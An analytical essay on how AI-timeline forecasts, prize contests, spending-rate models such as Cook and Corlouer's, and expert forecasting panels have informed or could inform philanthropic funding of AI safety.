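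Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky that a 10 to 50% chance of transformative AI by 2036 had felt like plenty of reason for urgent action, and that he had spent much of his time asking what to fund if only ten, five or three years remained. He compared himself to a trader, who has to decide whether to buy a stock but doesn't need a full probability distribution over its future price. Another participant thought that most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios where transformative AI came sooner and was riskier, because many staff believed those scenarios were the easiest to influence.

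These are recollections, some of them by people defending their own decisions, and Open Philanthropy has not published a budget divided by scenario. Karnofsky's 2016 statement shows that the chance of short timelines mattered to the decision to prioritise AI, so an error in the median would have done less damage to that decision. It could still have affected how quickly the money was spent, which the models in the next section address. Karnofsky thinks that following the advice of people with the shortest timelines would often have been worse, because they favoured alignment research over policy work and wanted to spend money quickly.

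### How the forecasts have aged

The dates in the 2020 report now look late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the report's premises impressively correct and its conclusion twenty years too late. That verdict compares the report with newer forecasts, because transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived (the world economy is not doubling every two and a half years). One participant in the Yudkowsky thread still gave 2045 as a median for its arrival.

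People who think the date was wrong disagree about the cause. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three and a half years, though the main study she used found a halving about every 16 months in image recognition. A defender of her report in the same thread thinks the bigger omission was that AI would speed up AI research before it became transformative. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, later modelled this effect. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* mainly blames the estimate of how much computation is needed.

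Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, had put his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet at the time and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky thought that a method that gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who sets the parameters only makes an intuition look rigorous. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. They could both be right. A funder can use such a model to find out which assumption it disagrees with, but it shouldn't treat the date as independent evidence.

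The AI forecasts that Open Philanthropy bought were also inaccurate. It paid the forecasting company Hypermind for predictions commissioned by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who advised Open Philanthropy. According to the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, the forecasters greatly underestimated progress, and the results on MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems, surprised nearly everyone. The better forecasters adjusted quickly after the first surprise. Cotra's forecast of training costs was much closer than the superforecasters'. In 2020 she predicted billion-dollar training runs by 2025, while superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million.

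### The Future Fund's prize

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its beliefs about AI and offered to pay whoever changed them. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, set these terms:

| Claim | Current probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes extinction or drastically curtails humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
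| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

AGI here meant AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or AI that transformed the world about as much. The fund would judge the entries itself. As a check, superforecasters chosen by Good Judgment would look for entries that the fund had wrongly passed over, and could recommend $200,000 or more for an entry that deserved one of the large prizes. Smaller prizes would go to useful analyses that did not reach any threshold.

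Beckstead wrote that if the fund learned it was wrong, it would change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. He said that reaching the thresholds would significantly alter the fund's thinking, but he did not say which grants it would stop or start at 7% or at 35%. The probabilities were his own and did not necessarily represent the views of his colleagues or the people who financed the fund.

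Some of the people Beckstead hoped to attract doubted that anyone could win. Open Philanthropy had already published expert reviews of the reports he relied on, and several were critical. The economist Dietrich Vollrath had put the chance of explosive economic growth at "like 0% low". Before spending weeks on another critique, one commenter wanted to know why these had not changed the fund's view. Davidson, who had written the reports, replied that many of the criticisms were about false precision and did not imply a different answer. Others said that three months was long enough to write down an existing argument but too short to develop a new one.

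FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, before the deadline, so nobody found out who was right. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note saying the prizes would very probably never be paid.

It is still unclear whether events since then would have earned the $500,000 prize for raising the 2043 forecast to 45%. Allowing for the chance that AGI doesn't come this century, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert survey implies about a 20% chance of AGI before 2039 and 40% before 2050, so its figure for 2043 must lie between those two, below the threshold. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%. The definitions differ, but the forecasts are far enough apart that the prize would probably depend on whom the judges trusted.

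### Open Philanthropy's contest

Later in November 2022, Schukraft (2022) promised a replacement in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The new contest accepted work published since the Future Fund's announcement, so people who had already started could still enter. The prizes were much smaller and totaled $225,000, with two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000.

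Open Philanthropy (2023) asked for essays on either the probability of AGI by January 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. After an initial screening removed entries that were not in good faith, judges picked at least 24 finalists and six winners. Considerations that changed a judge's beliefs counted for two thirds of the mark, and clarifying the concepts counted for one third. An essay could also win by changing the shape of a judge's probability distribution or by showing what research to do next, so the rules allowed prizes for useful arguments that would not have won under a fixed threshold.

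The judges already disagreed widely. Their probabilities of AGI by 2043 ran from about 10% to about 45%, the same two figures at which the Future Fund would have paid half a million dollars. Their probabilities of catastrophe ran from about 5% to about 50%, a wider range than the fund's corresponding figures of 7% and 35%. If shifts of that size should redirect a funder's money, then the way Open Philanthropy combined its staff's views, which it did not explain, mattered at least as much as any essay.

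*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported 135 submissions. The first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets were not pricing in advanced AI within 30 years, and to Quintin Pope, who disputed an argument, based on human evolution, that AI would suddenly become dangerous. Other winners argued that AI was unlikely to deceive its makers by default, or that training AI to imitate people was probably safe. Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, which it called the best recent challenge to its view of AI.

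Schukraft gave no new probabilities for the judges, even though changing their beliefs had been the main criterion. He warned that they did not accept every conclusion, that they had liked some arguments for conclusions they rejected, and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. Readers therefore can't tell whether the contest changed anyone's mind. Open Philanthropy had published the panel's range of probabilities before judging, and could have answered this with little extra work by publishing an updated range afterwards.

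Yudkowsky complained that all the prize money went to arguments for later dates or lower risk, just before the funder's own staff moved towards earlier dates. He saw this as a sign that a cautious institution rewards only comfortable criticism. The winning titles mostly fit his description, but the record doesn't show how many good entries argued the other way. AI progress since 2023 is stronger evidence against the essay on timelines than against the essays on risk, which could still be right.

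### Stating in advance which belief would move the money

Publishing a threshold gives critics a target and makes it harder for a funder to decide afterwards that an argument didn't matter. It could also leave a record of what the funder would otherwise have done, but only if the funder names the belief, the threshold and the change in spending. The Future Fund published the belief and the threshold. Cotra described the change in spending but gave no precise threshold.

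It is difficult to choose which belief a prize should try to change. A commenter on Beckstead's post pointed out that it would be very hard to argue the fund down from a 15% risk to 1.5%, but perhaps much easier to change its estimate of the cost of solving the problem by a factor of ten. Either change would have the same effect on the value of a grant, but only the argument about risk could win a large prize. Beckstead had also said he wanted to know whether the fund should focus on different aspects of AI, yet an essay showing that it should would not have qualified for the threshold prizes either. The fund replied that it had started with questions it could judge fairly cleanly.

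Others objected that paying only for large shifts would give authors a reason to leave out opposing evidence, and proposed paying in proportion to the change. But for a funder that can split its budget, the value of a shift is roughly proportional to the square of its size, so moving from 50% to 60% is worth about a hundred times as much as moving from 50% to 51%. By this reasoning, the Future Fund was right to concentrate its money on large shifts. Its rules also allowed it to share a prize among entries that together crossed a threshold.

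Publishing a funder's beliefs also makes it easier for applicants to repeat them. A researcher in the Yudkowsky thread, who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy, remembered asking someone at the funder for their view while working there. That person declined to share it because they didn't want grantees to adapt to it. Open Philanthropy kept its contest panel anonymous for a similar reason.

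A broader objection is that such prizes draw people away from direct work. Critics argued that making AI safe needs new ideas, and that a large reward for forecasting would divert some of the few people able to produce them, who are already motivated. A working technical solution would have lowered the Future Fund's 15% risk estimate, but the prize was an indirect way to seek one. The reply was that a fund convinced of a much higher risk might put almost all its money into AI, and one convinced of a much lower risk might stop funding the field.

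A contest can cost little compared with the grants it might improve. If each of the 135 entries to Open Philanthropy's contest took a month, together they took about 11 years of work, worth $1.7 million at $150,000 a year. Including the prizes, the contest would pay for itself if it made $100 million of grants about 2% more effective. That is a small improvement, but if the contest changed no grants, it would pay for itself only if the essays helped someone else.

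## Models of how fast to spend when the arrival of advanced AI is uncertain

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a tool that takes a funder's estimate of how likely AGI is to arrive in each year and produces a spending schedule, the share of its capital to spend each year. They tentatively concluded that the funders of AI safety work should together spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that these funders were spending at most 3%.

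### How the model works

In the model, one funder controls all the money meant for reducing risks from AI and chooses how much to spend each year on research and on influence. Research includes safety knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence is the funder's control over how others develop AGI, whether through personal connections or legislation. Whatever the funder doesn't spend stays invested.

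Let M be the funder's capital, R its stock of research and I its stock of influence, and let x and y be the yearly spending on research and influence in millions of dollars. With Cook's best guesses for the inputs, the stocks change like this:

dM/dt = rM − x − y

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c · y^0.2 · I^0.3 − 0.25I

Capital starts at $4 billion. Its growth rate r starts at 20% a year because the wealth funding the field had been growing quickly. The rate then falls towards 8.5% over about ten years. The exponents on x and y create diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget in one year produces only 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as much new research, so the funder does better by spreading its spending over several years.

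Research loses 3% of its value each year as it goes out of date. Influence loses 25%, because the AI companies that listen to the funder may stop being the important ones. The term I^0.3 reflects that having some influence makes it easier to gain more. The factor c represents competition from others who want to influence AI. It falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02, at which point influence costs fifty times as much as it did in 2015.

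The two stocks combine into a single measure of preparedness, S, which determines Q, the chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at that moment:

S = (γR^0.3 + (1 − γ)I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

The weight γ sets the importance of research relative to influence, and the exponent of 0.3 makes the two imperfect substitutes. Q follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparedness helps little at first, then a lot, then little again. The constant l sets how steep the curve is, and S₀ is the preparedness at which the chance of success is 50%.

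Finally, the funder enters two points from its AI timelines, such as a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and 75% by 2060. The tool fits a probability distribution p(t) to them and searches for the schedule that maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−0.02t) dt

This is the chance of success averaged over the possible arrival dates, discounted by 2% a year for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless.

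The main results assume no warning, but the funder may also get a late one, which Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm, and spend some of its remaining money in a final rush. A six-month warning in which the funder can spend 10% of its money raises U by 36%, and a one-year warning in which it can spend 20% raises U by 56%.

### The best rates and what they gain

Cook and Corlouer ran nine cases. They call safety "easy" if AGI arriving immediately would have a 25% chance of going well, "medium" if the chance is 10% and "hard" if it is 4%. The table shows the approximate best spending rate for 2022 to 2030, followed by the gain in U over spending a constant 4% a year.

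| Difficulty | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (gain 37.6%) | 18% (gain 18.4%) | 15% (gain 11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (gain 39.3%) | 12% (gain 14.9%) | 10% (gain 12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (gain 12.3%) | 8% (gain 5.9%) | 5–6.5% (gain 1.6%) |

Earlier AGI means faster spending in every row. A harder problem can mean either faster or slower spending, probably because of the S-shaped curve. A funder who faces a hard problem but has decades can save until it has enough to reach the steep part of the curve, but there is no time to save if AGI is likely within eight years.

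The published figures for the gains are inconsistent, partly because they use different comparisons. The best schedule is 5 to 15% better than spending exactly what the capital earns. Its gain over a projection of what funders were already doing is 15 to 50% in Cook and Corlouer's summary and 18 to 40% in their introduction. But six of the nine gains in the table are below 15%, and the text gives about 30% for the medium case with a 2040 median, twice the table's figure. Another version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* gives 5 to 35% in the summary and 5 to 40% in the introduction, which fits the table much better.

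These gains are all relative. With Cook and Corlouer's standard inputs, the best schedule gives a U of about 0.32, so a 15% gain adds around four percentage points. Judging by their results for smaller endowments, a funder with perfect timing could match the 4% policy with a little over three quarters of the money.

The tool has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". In November 2022 he added a simulation that treats nearly all of them as uncertain. In that simulation, the best fixed spending rate was 4 to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few samples, but a funder who doesn't trust any particular set of inputs should probably give these lower figures more weight than the 35%.

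### Why a simpler model gives a lower rate

Michael Dickens built a model with the same basic trade-off. A group of donors decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research will be enough. If the median date for AGI is around 2050, spending peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is ten years away, the donors spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1 to 2% after that. If it is a century away, they spend nothing for fifty years.

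The models probably differ most in how they treat leftover money. Dickens's donors can still do good with their capital after a friendly AGI arrives, so every dollar they spend on safety has a cost even if they succeed. Cook and Corlouer's funder gets nothing from money it hasn't spent. When Dickens tried that assumption in an earlier draft, the donors spent a much larger share of their money each decade, sometimes all of it. Cook has since guessed that capital most likely won't be useful once AI has automated science, which would favour spending faster.

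Dickens also assumes that donors can instantly turn any amount of money into research. In his model, they lose nothing by waiting and then spending a great deal at once, whereas Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3 makes spending that way very inefficient. He also leaves out the yearly rise in the price of influence and any discount for other catastrophes.

A simplified case shows how much the date alone matters. Suppose AGI has the same chance h of arriving each year, and every unit of research adds equally to the chance of success. The best policy is then to spend a constant share of capital:

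share = (h + d − ηr) / (1 − η)

Here d is the discount rate, r the return on investments and η the exponent for diminishing returns. With Cook's long-run values of 2%, 8.5% and 0.3, a median arrival in 8 years gives a share of about 12%, 18 years gives 5%, and 28 years gives 3%. These rates are fairly close to Dickens's, so much of the gap between them and Cook and Corlouer's 30% comes from Cook and Corlouer's other assumptions, such as the rising price of influence and the S-shaped curve.

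The curve may reverse the effect of investment returns. A higher return is a reason to save in the formula, but Cook and Corlouer found that faster growth raised the best spending rate, probably because a funder who will soon be rich would otherwise end up with more money than it can use.

### What better timelines are worth to a budget

Two months later, Cook (2022) used the model in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* to estimate how much a funder gains by correcting its timelines. He used two forecasts, one with a median of 2027 and one from Metaculus with a median of 2039. For a funder that switches from one forecast to the other, he calculated U under the old and new spending schedules, assuming that the new forecast is right.

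According to his summary, a funder gains 40% by correctly switching from near certainty in the later forecast to near certainty in the earlier one, and 20% by correctly switching the other way. The first gain is probably larger because a funder who expects AGI too late still has most of its money when AGI arrives, and in this model that money is worthless. A funder who expects AGI too early gives up investment returns but keeps most of the research it has bought.

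That summary is hard to reconcile with the rest of Cook's post, where he also writes that the greatest gains go to funders who are wrongly confident in short timelines, especially when safety is hard. That could be true in the hard case, where a funder who spends everything early may never reach the steep part of the curve, but he describes it as a general pattern. He is also less confident in these results than in the original spending rates. I would claim only that a large error in either direction loses tens of percent.

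Cook found little or no gain when a funder's credence in one of the forecasts changed by less than ten percentage points, and very little when it moved between 40% and 60%. U is almost flat near the best schedule, so the loss from an error grows roughly with the square of its size, as it did for the funder who could split a budget between two programmes. If switching entirely from one forecast to the other is worth 40%, a shift of ten points is worth about 0.4%. A funder who gives both forecasts equal weight is also already following a compromise between them, with a median of 2030.

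The 2026 forecasts are even further apart than Cook's pair, so it would be valuable for a funder to learn whether the AI Futures Project or the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right. But the expected gain is that value multiplied by the chance of finding out. A funder that gives short timelines a 10% chance should expect to gain only about 3% from learning the truth for certain. Monthly updates that move its credence by a few points don't justify revising its budget.

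Even a large correction might not have changed the direction of the advice in 2022, because funders were spending at most 3% and the recommended rate was higher in all nine of Cook and Corlouer's cases. Timelines affected how much faster funders should spend, but a funder who accepted the other inputs didn't need a forecast to know it should speed up.

### One funder or many

The economist Philip Trammell thought the model was largely on the right track for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget. A funder who controls only part of the budget has to consider how other funders will respond. If a small donor gives $10 million more this year, a large funder may give $10 million less and save the money, leaving total spending unchanged. Trammell had modelled the problem as a game between funders, which partly explains why he reached different conclusions.

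Cook replied that funders of AI safety share a goal, so treating them as a single funder is a reasonable approximation, and Trammell agreed that it might be. If other funders don't respond to what a small donor does, the advice to that donor becomes more extreme. Suppose a donor holds 1% of the field's capital, everyone else spends 3% of theirs a year, and the best rate for the field as a whole is 12%. Even if the donor gave away everything this year, the field's spending would reach only 4%.

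Trammell also found mistakes that he considered large enough to make the numerical results unreliable. One concerns the late warning. Research grows with spending to the power 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 after it, so the comparison between the two depends on the unit of money. For $100 million of spending, the first figure is about three times the second if the model counts in millions, but a hundred times the second if it counts in dollars. Cook pointed out that the main results avoid this problem because they assume no warning. His simulation seems to avoid it too, because it uses the same returns before and after. He has not recalculated the gains from a warning.

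### Running out of good projects

In the model, funders never run out of projects, but each project is slightly less useful than the last. Readers objected that funders may already be supporting everything that looks worthwhile, and that spending much faster could do harm, for example by giving the field a reputation for waste. Cook and Corlouer accept that funders lacked large, high-return projects and people to vet them. They expected this shortage to ease as grantmakers started new projects, but their tool can't represent returns that change over time.

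This objection affects how soon a funder can reach the target spending rate more than what that rate should be. A funder that can't sensibly spend 12% this year can pay for training and new organisations that would let it spend 12% later. Dickens made a similar reply to a reader who thought Open Philanthropy set its pace by the supply of good projects, not by its timelines. He argued that knowing the best rate still matters if the field can grow.

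Cook and Corlouer consider the lack of outside research their model's biggest weakness, especially if AGI is decades away. Universities and companies also do safety research, but in the model nearly all progress depends on the funder. If others will eventually solve the problem, the funder's spending schedule matters much less.

### Whether money does most good if AGI comes soon

Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) disputes the argument that funders should concentrate on early arrival dates for AGI even if later ones are as likely. People who make this argument say that fewer people are prepared for early arrival and that the danger is greater. The note uses "leverage" for the effect that an effort would have if AGI came at a given time. To decide where to focus, a funder has to multiply leverage by the probability of that timing.

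For work that prevents AI from taking over, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Two of the paper's authors estimated how good that future would be if AI research were fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. Each multiplied four probabilities, including the chance of avoiding an extreme concentration of power and the chance that people with good enough values keep some influence. One got 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, while the other got 0.044 and 0.068. Their estimates differ about fivefold, but both think the future would be 30 to 50% better if full automation came in 2035 rather than 2027.

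Someone who could reduce the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage that. Funders probably can't, because too few people could be trained in time to use tens of billions of dollars. With a slower transition, funders might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research and that humans can control. Forethought therefore advises funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. It advises people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover to focus on even later dates.

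Cook and Corlouer treat success as equally valuable whenever it comes, apart from a 2% annual discount, which reduces its value by about 15% over eight years. An improvement of 30 to 50% would more than cancel that reduction, which gives their funder a reason to save. In their results, though, saving for a late arrival was rarely worthwhile when AGI was likely to come soon.

The estimates are too fragile to justify a large change in spending. The authors call the probabilities guesses and say that on another day they might have ranked 2027 first. The estimates also depend heavily on how likely China is to lead in AI by 2035 and how much worse that would be. Differences in probability can easily outweigh the difference in leverage. A funder who thinks arrival around 2027 is twice as likely as arrival around 2035 should favour the later date only if its leverage then is more than twice as high.

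### New money from AI companies

Cook and Corlouer's estimate of available capital was out of date within weeks. They counted $32.3 billion in the wider effective altruism movement, including $17 billion that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and assumed that roughly 15% of the total would go to AI safety. FTX went bankrupt the next month. Without his fortune, the same method gives about $2.3 billion for AI safety instead of at least $4 billion, and growth since 2015 of about 6% a year instead of 20%. Both changes lower the model's optimal spending rate, but it is still higher than the rate at which funders were spending.

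By 2026 the same input could be far too low. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that $370 billion of new philanthropic wealth was coming. The Next Web reports that the figure combines the assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said that spending 10% of this a year would come to about $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends (interview in Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

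A 10% rate looks optimistic for the first few years. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, reported in March that the OpenAI Foundation had promised $1 billion in grants over the following year. That is less than half a percent of the foundation's assets, which PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, puts at $221.5 billion. However, the foundation is still building its staff, and most of its wealth is a stake in a company that has yet to go public.

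Only part of the new money would go to AI safety. In PierreChuzeville's main scenario, the funding available to the field rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays about level. The field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion in 2028 and would not catch up until 2033, by which time about $20 billion would have built up unspent. PierreChuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast. Almost all of the jump depends on shareholders in two AI companies being able to sell their shares in the same year.

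If the jump does come, funders who already have money should spend it quickly. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3, the research that one more dollar buys is inversely proportional to total spending raised to the power 0.7. A dollar in 2028 would buy a little over half as much research as one in 2027 if the field spent $0.92 billion, and about a seventh as much in the unlikely case that it spent the full $6.84 billion. Few investments could grow enough in a year to make up for that. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 appeal, also argues for early funding because American politicians are still deciding what they think about AI and talented young people are choosing their careers now.

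Cook and Corlouer considered adding donors who arrive later and doubted that it would change their advice much. But their experiments were preliminary, and a seventeenfold rise in one year is an extreme case. A funder could also spend its reserves expecting money that never comes. Grantees who had counted on FTX faced a similar problem.

The new fortunes also depend on AI progress. Forethought notes that shares in today's leading AI companies are a better investment if AGI comes soon, because a slower path leaves more time for a crash or for rivals to overtake them. So funders with these shares would have the most money in the scenarios with the least time to spend it. Cook and Corlouer's model doesn't capture this link because it treats investment returns and the arrival of AGI as independent.

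### Funders outside AI

AI timelines also matter to funders with no interest in AI safety. Cook's companion model in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* divides work on global health and animal welfare into fast and slow programmes. Fast programmes, such as pain relief, have immediate benefits that don't last. Slow programmes, such as education or a new animal welfare law, help for many years, but Cook assumes that these benefits end when AGI arrives. He therefore multiplies each year's benefit from a slow programme by the chance that AGI has not arrived by then.

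The effect is smaller than it may seem. Suppose a slow programme gives one unit of benefit a year for twenty years, and a fast one gives five units at once. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the slow programme has an expected benefit of 8.8 units. The two programmes are about equal if the chance is 20% a year, which means a two-thirds chance of AGI within five years. A funder would have to expect AGI very soon to justify abandoning most slow programmes, though it should move some money sooner if the fast ones are nearly as good.

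One commenter thought it would be close to parody for a funder to expect AGI within a year or so and respond by buying fast welfare improvements instead of trying to influence what happens next. Cook conceded this but expected the idea to become more acceptable as AGI gets closer, and thought it worth some planning because so much money is involved.

In August 2026, a grantmaker who works on alternatives to meat argued in *Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more* that funders outside AI should also plan for transformative AI. The author puts the chance that it arrives within about six years at 50% or more, but thinks that even a 25% chance within five years would almost certainly justify some preparation now. The author suggests choosing grants that would remain useful, or become more useful, if science suddenly sped up. For example, if AI makes cultivated meat much easier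 to develop, regulation may become the main obstacle, so work on regulation is worth more now. The author compares this to the 2024 American election, when global health funders faced about even odds of a Trump victory but mostly didn't prepare for its possible effects on foreign aid.

### Whether anyone has used these models

No funder is known to have set its budget with Cook and Corlouer's tool, Dickens's model or anything similar. PierreChuzeville estimates that AI safety received about $220 million in 2025. The recommended spending in Cook and Corlouer's medium case, with a median arrival date of 2040 for advanced AI, would have been roughly $480 million a year from the start, though that figure assumed a fortune that no longer existed.

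Coefficient Giving has sped up its spending. Berger told Smith that it had already spent more than twice as much in 2026 as in all of 2025, and it was on track to give away $2 billion. Asked how large the organisation might become, he said "we have basically no idea". Most of the models imply that funders should spend faster, but more donors or better projects could also explain the increase, and Berger didn't mention a spending model.

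Forecasts of future funding may have had more influence. The grantmaker who wrote in August reports that some funders are spending more this year so that their spending will rise less abruptly if the new fortunes arrive. They could do that without knowing when AGI will come.

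## Expert panels on AI progress, and how to choose questions that matter to a decision

A spending model needs a probability distribution over arrival dates, and a funder that doesn't trust its own distribution can ask an expert panel for one. The Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by Philip Tetlock, has run two large exercises that could supply it: a tournament in 2022 and a panel that has answered questions about AI since 2025. Enough time has passed to check some forecasts from both.

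### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the two groups as having different qualifications for predicting the future. The experts had studied the threats and the superforecasters had been accurate over short periods, but nobody knew which mattered more for a question about 2100.

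The participants competed in teams for prize money over four stages of forecasting and debate. The organisers wanted accurate forecasts, but they also gave participants a reason to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This is unusual, and Sempere complains that the scoring rules in most tournaments encourage forecasters to withhold what they know.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the superforecasters and experts were supposed to pool their strengths and converge on good estimates, but they failed to do so. On AI they remained far apart even about the near future. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%.

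### How the first forecasts turned out

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of them were about AI systems' results on tests, including MATH (mathematics), MMLU (general academic knowledge) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

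| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every test. The experts' better AI forecasts may reflect optimism about technology as much as knowledge of AI, because they also predicted faster progress than the superforecasters on climate technology, where they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters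 had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual did no better than two simple algorithms, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The algorithms had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, and none that it beat the trend. A funder about to commission a panel should first extend the trend on a chart, which costs nothing, and ask what the panel might add.

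The organisers had also hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose views about the distant future to trust, but so far the correlations between participants' early accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 have all been close to zero. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030.

### A panel that answers every month

Surveys of AI researchers, like a single tournament, don't show why answers change from one survey to the next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the researchers' median date for AGI moved from 2061 in results published in 2018 to 2047 in a 2023 survey. The evidence may have persuaded them, different people may have answered, or they may have followed an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. That habit would fit the 2047 answer but not the 2061 one, which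 was more than forty years away.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids the last problem by questioning the same people repeatedly. It started in the summer of 2025, and the institute plans to run it for three years, with roughly monthly surveys. The experts include AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers and economists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions, and the institute weights the public's answers to match the American population. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,071,000 over two years from its AI risk budget to create the panel.

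Panelists give probabilities, dates or quantities, along with their reasons, and the institute usually reports the median for each group. The median hides both each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that each accounted for about half of the variance in the experts' forecasts. A funder who uses one typical expert's range therefore leaves out about half of the variance, and would need to widen that range by about 40% to represent the whole group.

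The wording of one early question led the institute to misreport the answers. The question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025), experts were asked to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists" would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. On average, they predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario, which the institute first presented as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

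The share of a panel that panelists expect to vote for a scenario isn't the probability of that scenario. If every panelist is sure that 23% of the panel will vote for "rapid" in 2030, they may all think rapid progress very unlikely, since they expect most votes to go to other scenarios. But the average answer is also 23% if they expect a unanimous vote and see a 23% chance that it will be for "rapid". A funder deciding whether to prepare for rapid progress needs to know which of these the panelists meant. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, as readers acknowledge in the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. A commenter on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* pointed out that researchers often have a good reason to ask people about others' opinions, since it can make them more candid about their own.

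The newer AGI question, which produced the panel's median of 2050, also depends on a vote. Panelists estimate the chance that more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. Their answer is a genuine probability, but it is the probability of a change in expert opinion, which could come some time after the technology.

### What the panel thinks now, and how accurate it has been

The panelists' expectations of AI rose slightly between the first survey and the eighth, which closed in May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both surveys, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters are now close to the experts, and they should have moved in that direction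 given the tournament's results.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the ninth survey, panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' estimates as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

Few of the panel's questions have been resolved, and the early signs resemble those from the tournament. When the institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, its report on the panel's fourth survey, it said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

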